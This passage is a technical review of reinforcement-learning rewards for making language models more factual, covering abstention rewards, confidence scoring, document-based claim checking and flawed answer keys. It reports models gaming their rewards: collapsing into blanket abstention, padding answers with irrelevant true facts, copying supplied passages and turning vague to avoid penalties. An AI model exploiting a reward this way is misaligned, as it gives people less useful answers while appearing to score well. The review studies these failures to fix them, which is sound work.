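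Raising the reward for abstention made the model abstain more often and give fewer wrong answers, as expected. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention reward of a makes answering worthwhile when q, the probability of being right, exceeds (1 + a)/2. Setting a to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore gives thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Across these settings, abstentions on CRAG with documents rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. Wei and colleagues recommend a = 0 because it gave the highest score, but their score is accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers, which is the same as the average reward when a = 0. The highest setting might be better where errors do more harm.

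They also tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This didn't improve on the plain ternary reward, possibly because the labels went out of date as the model changed.

### Collapse into abstention

A fixed ternary reward can also make a model stop answering. Gao, Huang and colleagues (*KARL*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and recorded the mix of replies in each group. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Such a group always makes abstaining more likely, as in the last row of the first table. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because every reward was equal.

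Gao and colleagues used an adaptive reward, in which the score for abstaining depends on whether any reply in the group was right. An abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one reply was right, and +1 if none was. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use the binary reward instead, which gives no update for groups without a right answer. In the second stage, every question uses the adaptive reward.

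| Training (tested on Natural Questions) | Llama 3.1 8B: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3% | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7% | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0% |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5% | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7% | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2% |

The first stage seems to matter more than the adaptive reward. Llama trained with the adaptive reward alone from the start answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%, close to its results with the fixed ternary reward. This is expected, because dividing by the group's spread gives the two rewards identical advantages in groups with no right answer. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining. It then never sampled an abstention in the second stage, so it could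 not relearn to abstain.

Whether KARL improves on the fixed ternary reward depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. With KARL, Llama's right answers rose by 7.8 points and its wrong answers by 5.2, which is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. Qwen's right answers rose by 14.4 points and its wrong answers by 19.1, so the fixed reward was better if the penalty equals the credit. KARL scores higher for both models on the paper's own reliability measure because that measure heavily penalises frequent abstention.

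The adaptive reward also favors answering over abstaining even when the chance of being right is low. Suppose seven of the eight replies in a group attempt an answer, and any attempt is right with probability q. For the eighth reply, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if q exceeds (1 − q)⁷, the chance that the other seven are all wrong. This threshold is about 20%, and it is lower for larger groups.

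### One model for several penalties

Training with a fixed penalty sets a single threshold, but a medical user and a pub quiz player need different ones. Wu and colleagues (2025) put a randomly chosen threshold p in each prompt and used the matching penalty, p/(1 − p), in the reward, but the model's behaviour barely changed with p. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to dividing by the group's standard deviation.

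In a group with one abstention and three wrong answers, the penalty at p = 50% is 1, and the advantages are +1.73 for the abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer. At p = 90% the penalty is 9, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty has no effect on the advantages in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and few groups contain all three.

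He et al. subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by its standard deviation. The abstention's advantage is then 0.75 at p = 50% and 6.75 at p = 90%. Because large penalties can now dominate the update, the researchers multiply all rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't move the threshold, because it scales the rewards for right and wrong answers equally. Training was unstable with b fixed at 0, and when b was fixed at 1, the model again failed to tell the targets apart.

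Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions when the target accuracy was 10% and on 49% when it was 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the higher target. On SimpleQA Verified, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary RLVR, though it made fewer errors because it answered fewer questions. The method seems to work better for mathematics, where a model can often detect that its reasoning has gone wrong, than for isolated facts.

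### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach has the model always answer, but also state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose the reward

R = z − (s − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when s equals the true chance q. A model that is 60% likely to be right and says so gets 0.84 if right and −0.36 if wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it claims certainty, the average is only 0.20.

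An answer given with its true probability of being correct, q, scores q² on average, so the best policy is to give the most probable answer and state that probability. An absurd answer given with zero confidence scores exactly 0. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer given with its true probability of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, which is lower than the absurd answer's score of 0.

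This reward is closely related to the penalties for guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − p, a wrong one −p and an abstention 0, so that answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds the threshold p. A model that states confidence s is in effect answering at every threshold below s and abstaining above it. Integrating its reward over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives sz − s²/2, which is half of R. Training on stated confidence therefore covers all the penalties at once, but somebody must still choose a threshold before the system can withhold an answer.

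Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary RLVR and 0.21 with the new reward. This is a large improvement, but a user still could not safely rely on the model's stated confidence for unfamiliar kinds of question.

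The comparison by He et al. is less encouraging about obscure facts. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the confidence reward and withheld answers whose confidence fell below each threshold. Its average score on SimpleQA Verified was −0.311, compared with −0.309 for ordinary RLVR and −0.132 for their own method. The confidence-trained model also expressed its confidence only in multiples of 0.1.

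That last detail fits a problem described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Training can only reinforce confidence values that the model samples. If the model nearly always writes 0.9, it rarely learns that 0.3 would have received a higher reward, just as it rarely learns a birthday it never guesses. Another successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as the confidence it attaches to its final answer.

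### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

Developers use RLVR mainly to teach models to reason through problems before answering. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which this training made models hallucinate more, especially when the reward depended only on correctness. In their own experiment, ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA widened the calibration gap on other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46.

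The effect of a binary reward on the number of wrong answers depends on how often the model abstained before training. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the reward raised Llama's right answers by 17.6 points and reduced its abstentions by 6 points, so its wrong answers fell by 11.6 points. Qwen had been abstaining on 32.5% of questions, and its wrong answers rose by 18.5 points while its right answers rose by 14. The effect also depends on whether the model has access to documents. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the binary reward increased Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 63% without documents and reduced them from 54% to 48% with documents. These figures do not show whether the additional right answers reflect new knowledge or better recall.

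Recent commercial models show no single trend either. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 28% of questions on average, compared with 33% for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, but GPT-5 was also slightly less accurate. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have risen with some releases and fallen with others. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because companies change many things between releases.

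The experiment by Damani and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Both of their trained models started from the same base model and learned to reason on the same questions with the same basic algorithm. On other datasets, the calibration gap grew with the binary reward but fell from 0.40 to 0.21 when the reward also scored confidence. At least in this case, the damage came from the binary reward and not from learning to reason.

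## Checking long answers against documents

A program can check a date by comparing it with a reference answer, but a biography can be written in many good ways, and no answer key lists them all. The usual alternative is to check each statement in a long answer against documents. This requires a corpus that covers the subject and a model that can judge whether a passage supports a claim.

### From claims to a score

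VeriScore, a common method from 2024, uses a language model to split the answer into verifiable claims, a search engine to look for evidence on each claim, and a model to judge whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports F of the T claims, the answer's precision is F/T.

The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning because every sampled answer needs a score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with 32 graphics processors serving the judge. Checking also takes many searches. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured about 33 searches and 336,000 tokens of model input per answer. In *EAVer*, Yu (2026) trained a verifier that searches only when it is uncertain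 and groups related claims so they can share evidence.

### Ten claims about one schoolteacher

Suppose a model's draft makes ten claims about Solheim, of which the documents support seven and contradict three. A second version omits the five claims the model is least sure of, three supported and two contradicted, which leaves four supported claims and one contradicted. A third version says only that she was a schoolteacher, which the documents support. The table shows how the three versions score under five possible rewards.

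| Answer | F/T | F/(T + 1) | F/(T + 1) + 0.1 log(1 + F) | F1 with K = 10 | 1 if nothing is contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, seven supported | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Five claims, four supported | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0 |
| One claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 1 |

Scoring answers on precision alone discourages informative answers. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer, so a model gets the highest expected score by stating only the fact it is surest of.

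Adding 1 to the denominator halves the score of a single true claim but barely affects a long answer. The logarithm adds a reward for each supported claim, and this reward shrinks as the answer grows. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is F/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of facts a good answer should contain. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims per answer in a pool of models' answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the pool could shift F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

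### Rewarding detail and relevance

At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where B is 1 if a model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the importance of detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six test sets. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

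| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

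The most precise answers were also the least popular, because the model had padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term reduced this padding but slightly lowered precision. Training on the precision term alone did not make answers less detailed, perhaps because the extra 1 in the denominator already favours longer answers.

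Recall is harder to reward because nobody has a list of every fact that belongs in a good answer. Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu approximated such a list by sampling eight answers to each question from the untrained model, checking the claims against Wikipedia, and keeping the important supported ones as a checklist. They also trained a small model on the checked claims to estimate whether a new claim was true, so that reinforcement learning could run without searches.

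Training Qwen2.5 14B on the truth estimates alone raised its precision on one test set from 0.44 to 0.72 but lowered its recall from 0.66 to 0.37. Training on the checklist alone gave a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.68. Weighting the two equally gave a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.68. The checklist contains only facts that the model could already state before this training, so the method helps a model express facts it has already learned but does not teach it new ones.

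Rewarding coverage alone can cause the opposite problem, making answers longer and less accurate. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Eat Your Precision* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should cover. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 10.6% of comparisons. Combining coverage with the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary raised this to 68.0%. The grader judged correctness without retrieved documents, so the check depended on the grader's existing knowledge.

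### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces claim-by-claim scoring with one verdict on the whole answer. Its method, Binary RAR, retrieves eight passages from web pages saved in advance and has a model look for contradictions between them and the answer. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. Judging the whole answer is two to four times faster than VeriScore, and the model being trained can't earn partial credit by changing its style.

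Training with Binary RAR lowered the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while training with VeriScore as the reward lowered it to 40.6%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, barely changed with Binary RAR, from 54.7 to 53.9, but fell to 42.2 with VeriScore. In biographies, Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

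The model also learned to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, it abstained on 55.2% after training, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The published figures imply that wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had not forgotten the facts.

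Binary RAR gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer because an abstention contradicts nothing, whereas the ternary reward gives a higher reward to a right answer. With Binary RAR alone, a model would maximize its reward by abstaining whenever its answer might be wrong. A separate penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps it answering. When the researchers cut that penalty to a third in one test, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

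### Counting co-occurrences

CorVer, a method from *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), needs no judge. It trains models to reason and then give a short answer, and it scores each sentence, including those in the reasoning. A small model extracts a subject and an object from the sentence, and CorVer uses an index to count how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The score is −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

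These counts are a weak signal, so CorVer also rewards a final answer that matches a reference answer. On Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy over five question sets was 30.3% before training. It rose to about 32.5% with either the counts or the reference answers alone, and to 37.7% with both. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses a neural network to check each reasoning step. On two Qwen3 models, training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer and 10 hours with Li and Ng's method. Average accuracy was 3.5 points higher with CorVer.

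The counts don't measure how the subject and object are related. Wikipedia often mentions Marie Curie near Paris, so "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would probably be rewarded, although she was born in Warsaw. Stating Solheim's true birthday would be penalised because Wikipedia never mentions it. On PopQA, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 points for the least popular.

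### Vague and copied text

A vague claim is harder to contradict than a specific one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the effect of this in models that describe another model's internal activity in words. Penalising false claims throughout training reduced errors in the descriptions but made them vaguer and more hedged. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. Without the penalty, the description wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while with it the description read "likely university setting". Restricting the penalty to a short final phase of training improved accuracy and made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

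When the documents are in the prompt, a model can also copy them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. The reward rose from 87% to 99%, but the copied share of the text rose from 39% to 73%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The text contained 28% of the expected short answers, down from 46%. Penalising copying made the model decline 65% of questions, and many of the remaining sentences only restated the question.

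Their remedy gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the passages support. It also computes advantages by comparing sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in the same answer as a good one. Across 20 combinations of model and test set, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%.

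### Independent comparisons

Later tests found smaller gains than the original papers. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five methods, including Meta's, and tested the resulting models on the same questions. None improved substantially on the original model. With Meta's reward, precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 34.2%. The highest precision, 37.4%, came from a method whose biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, much like the one-line answer about Solheim. About two fifths of the biographies from the original model and the other four methods contained true but irrelevant claims. The comparison doesn't fully refute Meta's result, because Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters.

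*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) tested Binary RAR with an F1 score that counts recall. Average F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's score hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the model dropped most of its wrong claims and kept nearly all the correct ones. The paper compared Binary RAR with its own method, which trains a model to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and base its answer on the reliable ones. This method scored 69.1 on Qwen3-8B, or 70.6 with further training from a stronger model.

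### Errors shared by the model and its judge

A judge that makes the same factual error as the model it grades will reward that error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same family, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and more capable versions did not remove the correlation.

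Giving the judge documents should help, because it can read the relevant fact instead of recalling it. But the judge may still rely on memory when the passages are unclear, and developers often choose a judge from the same family as the model being trained. Binary RAR used a Qwen3 judge to train Qwen3 models, and Meta used a Llama judge to train a Llama model. Fan, Hao and colleagues suggest that a judge and a model trained on similar text may lack the same rare facts, though they did not test this. Their counts don't depend on a judge's memory, but they penalise rarely mentioned facts.

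### Gaps and errors in the documents

A successful check shows that a chosen corpus supports a claim, and training treats that support as a proxy for truth. The choice of corpus can matter more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

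The judge was also less reliable when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. Among claims on which two human annotators agreed, 97% of its acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If such a judge were used as a training reward, it would often penalise claims that the evidence supports.

Gaps in the corpus make VeriScore too strict and Binary RAR too lenient. If a search misses the transcript with Solheim's birthday, VeriScore counts the true date as unsupported. Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so it would give full reward to both the true date and an invented one. Its developers discarded training questions with fewer than three retrieved pages, which removes many such cases but also gives the model less training on obscure subjects.

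If the retrieved transcript has the wrong date, both methods will reward that date and penalise the true one. Retrieving more pages can expose an error that appears on only a few of them, but it can make an error repeated across many pages look better supported. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour repeated claims over those from more authoritative sources, which suggests that repetition could also mislead a judge.

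## What limits labelled answers

Reference answers, like documents, can be missing or wrong. They are also expensive to write for hard questions, and comparing a model's answer with one gives the model very little information.

### The price of a hard question

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 attempts succeeded, and 2,500 of those questions made the final set. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 per final question. This understates the cost, because the prizes covered only 550 questions and the other contributors worked for co-authorship.

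Large AI companies can more easily pay for new problems than find people qualified to write them. At $200 each, the 17,000 problems in DAPO-17k, a common training set for mathematics, would cost $3.4 million, which a large company could afford. Developers avoid most of this expense by collecting problems that come with answers from contests and textbooks. Few people can write a question that is too hard for the model and also answer it correctly. Even specialists often gave answers that differed from the key on GPQA. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable answers will become increasingly hard to get as models match or surpass experts in specialised fields.

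Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key that no model matches, and models answer 85% of the other questions correctly. The filter keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys and about 143 of the others, so 26% of the questions it keeps have a wrong key. If the models improve to 95%, the filter keeps only about 48 of the others, and just over half of the kept questions have a wrong key, even though the question writers make errors at the same rate as before.

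### Errors in the answer key

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer in full. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The research company FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading based on published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

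In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) audited all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts then accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 revised questions had a wrong answer key.

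The models' scores give a better estimate of the share of flawed questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the auditors changed, and from 33% to 43% on the full text-only set. Dividing the second gain by the first implies that the auditors changed about 26% of the text-only questions, and four other models' scores give the same figure. The true share of flawed questions could be higher, because the auditors left uncertain ones unchanged. However, the auditors used models' answers as evidence, so some corrections may have brought the answer key closer to models' usual answers.

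Some corrections are also debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft tokens, which the large one accepts or rejects. One question was about the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because two computing routines round numbers slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula. The right answer depends on whether the question is about the algorithm in theory or how it runs on a real machine.

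Tests of computer programs have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a working program with a different function name would fail.

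OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete solutions, which may explain part of this. The model may also have memorised some solutions, since the earlier audit found that leading models could reproduce details of some published SWE-bench solutions.

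During training, a wrong answer key reinforces an error only if some of the model's sampled answers match it. If none match, the question wastes computation. A test that rejects all correct programs also wastes computation, while one that checks too little rewards faulty programs.

### At most one bit per attempt

A correct key still conveys little per attempt. If an answer has probability q of being right, a right-or-wrong verdict on it carries on average

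H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This is 1 bit when q is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10% and 0.08 when it is 1%. Pretraining, with a correction at every token, supplies far more. A page with Solheim's birthday gives all 8.5 bits of the date in one step, while a verdict on a random guess gives about 0.03.

A group of n answers also gives an update only if it contains both right and wrong ones, which has a probability of

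1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

Some training methods compare a model's answers to the same question, so correctness labels provide a signal only when some answers are right and others are wrong. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, eight independent answers will include both kinds 99% of the time. If that chance is 1% or 99%, they will include both only 8% of the time. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, even if every label is correct.

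These limits apply to what a model can learn about the world from verdicts. They don't limit how much verdicts can change its behaviour, because a small amount of information can determine which of its existing methods it uses.

### New ability or better use of old

In 2025 Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether RLVR gives models new abilities. They compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The RLVR-trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and often solved more problems with tens or hundreds of samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

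An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, while the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one sample per problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 47.5%. With 256 samples per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

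One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems. Guessing is also much less likely to produce a program that passes its tests. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an answer only if a model also judged the reasoning behind it correct, trained models outperformed base models even with many samples.

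Longer training also changes the result. In the 2025 ProRL project, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded even though every sample from the starting model had failed. The gains were largest on tasks the starting model did worst on. On some mathematics tests, pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

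The distinction between old and new ability also blurs on long problems. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will complete 30 steps without an error about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete all 30 steps 21% of the time. The base model could already produce the solution, but so rarely that no user would have seen it.

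A model can't work out an isolated fact, such as Solheim's birthday, through a series of reliable steps, so if it hasn't stored the date, it can only guess. RLVR can make stored facts easier to recall, which may explain some of the gains on trivia questions.

### Learning from eight questions

If RLVR mostly changes how a model uses its existing abilities, a few labels might be enough. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, using Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered correctly in some but not all of 16 attempts. The smallest models never solved the graph puzzles, so the researchers trained only the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on those.

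The table shows results from training on eight questions. A run counts as having levelled off when its training reward first comes within 1% of its maximum. Gains are measured up to that step, in percentage points. MATH-500 is a mathematics test and SCP-Hard is a science test.

| Model | Subject of the eight questions | Steps until reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
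| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Science | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |

Training on 2,048 mathematics questions had done no better for any of the three models at the step where the eight-question run levelled off. Llama needed at least 512 questions for substantial gains because it quickly memorised the answers to smaller sets.

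The full run produced about 254,000 verdicts (496 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt), but all were based on the same eight reference answers. If each reference answer were a whole number below 1,000, the eight would contain only about 80 bits of information. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from what the model had already learned. Some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning. Mingqi Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 questions from their opening words, which suggests that the test was in its pretraining data.

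Rahman and colleagues corrupted some of the labels by replacing the reference answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the labels made little difference. Qwen continued to improve in mathematics and science with 70% corrupted, perhaps because unrelated errors partly cancel out, while errors with a common pattern would not. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama did worse in mathematics and science, and Qwen did worse on graph puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate at every level of corruption, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

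Removing the labels worked less well. Rewarding confident predictions eventually made performance collapse in every setting. A majority-vote reward, which treats the model's most common answer as correct, helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B's performance in science improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, although the researchers had expected less variety from the failing models. A better predictor of failure was whether another language model judged that the reasoning supported the final answer. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that didn't justify them. To test whether earlier training could fix this, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 3B base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning or only final solutions. Full reasoning led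 to larger gains from eight questions and from majority voting. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining increased these gains further, and the combination also worked with 70% of labels corrupted.

This remedy moves much of the need for labels to an earlier stage. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached a correct final answer, so they needed reference answers for the 43,500 problems. Their results show that the last stage of training can need very few labels when earlier stages have prepared the model well. However, the results come from small models, and the models that failed differed from the others in more than the quality of their reasoning.

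### Transfer to claims nobody checks

Training a model on one subject can make it more accurate on another. In the table, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained as much on the mathematics test from eight science questions as from eight mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on the same test after training on graph puzzles. But every test in the study has reference answers, so these results don't show whether a model also becomes more accurate on subjects without them, such as the causes of a war.

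The reasoning before an answer offers some evidence about transfer, because the reward didn't depend on it. Llama's case shows that final answers can improve while the reasoning remains unsound. Similarly, in experiments by Damani and colleagues, calibration improved on new question sets only when the reward also depended on stated confidence. Transfer therefore seems more likely for a general habit that the reward covers, such as judging one's own uncertainty, than for knowledge of unrelated facts.

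### Choosing which questions to label

When labels are scarce, a developer can spend them on the questions where they change training most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure this change as the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed with the true label and one with the majority answer:

gap = ‖A_true − A_majority‖

Suppose three of four samples give Solheim's birthday as "9 June" and one gives the correct date, "14 March". Using the majority answer as the label gives each "9 June" sample an advantage of +0.58 and the "14 March" sample −1.73. The true label reverses all four signs, so the Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 4. If no sample has the right date, the true label gives four zeros and the distance is 2. If the majority is right, the distance is 0 and a true label would add nothing.

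A developer can't calculate the gap before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it from the answers, their lengths and the model's internal states. One selects questions whose majority answer is probably right, and these are used for training without labels. The other chooses which of the remaining questions to label, and the rest are left out of training. The researchers tested this method, called CARE, by hiding all the labels in DAPO-17k and then revealing 20%. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

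| Model | Before training | Majority vote, no labels | 20% labelled at random, majority vote for the rest | 20% labelled with CARE | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

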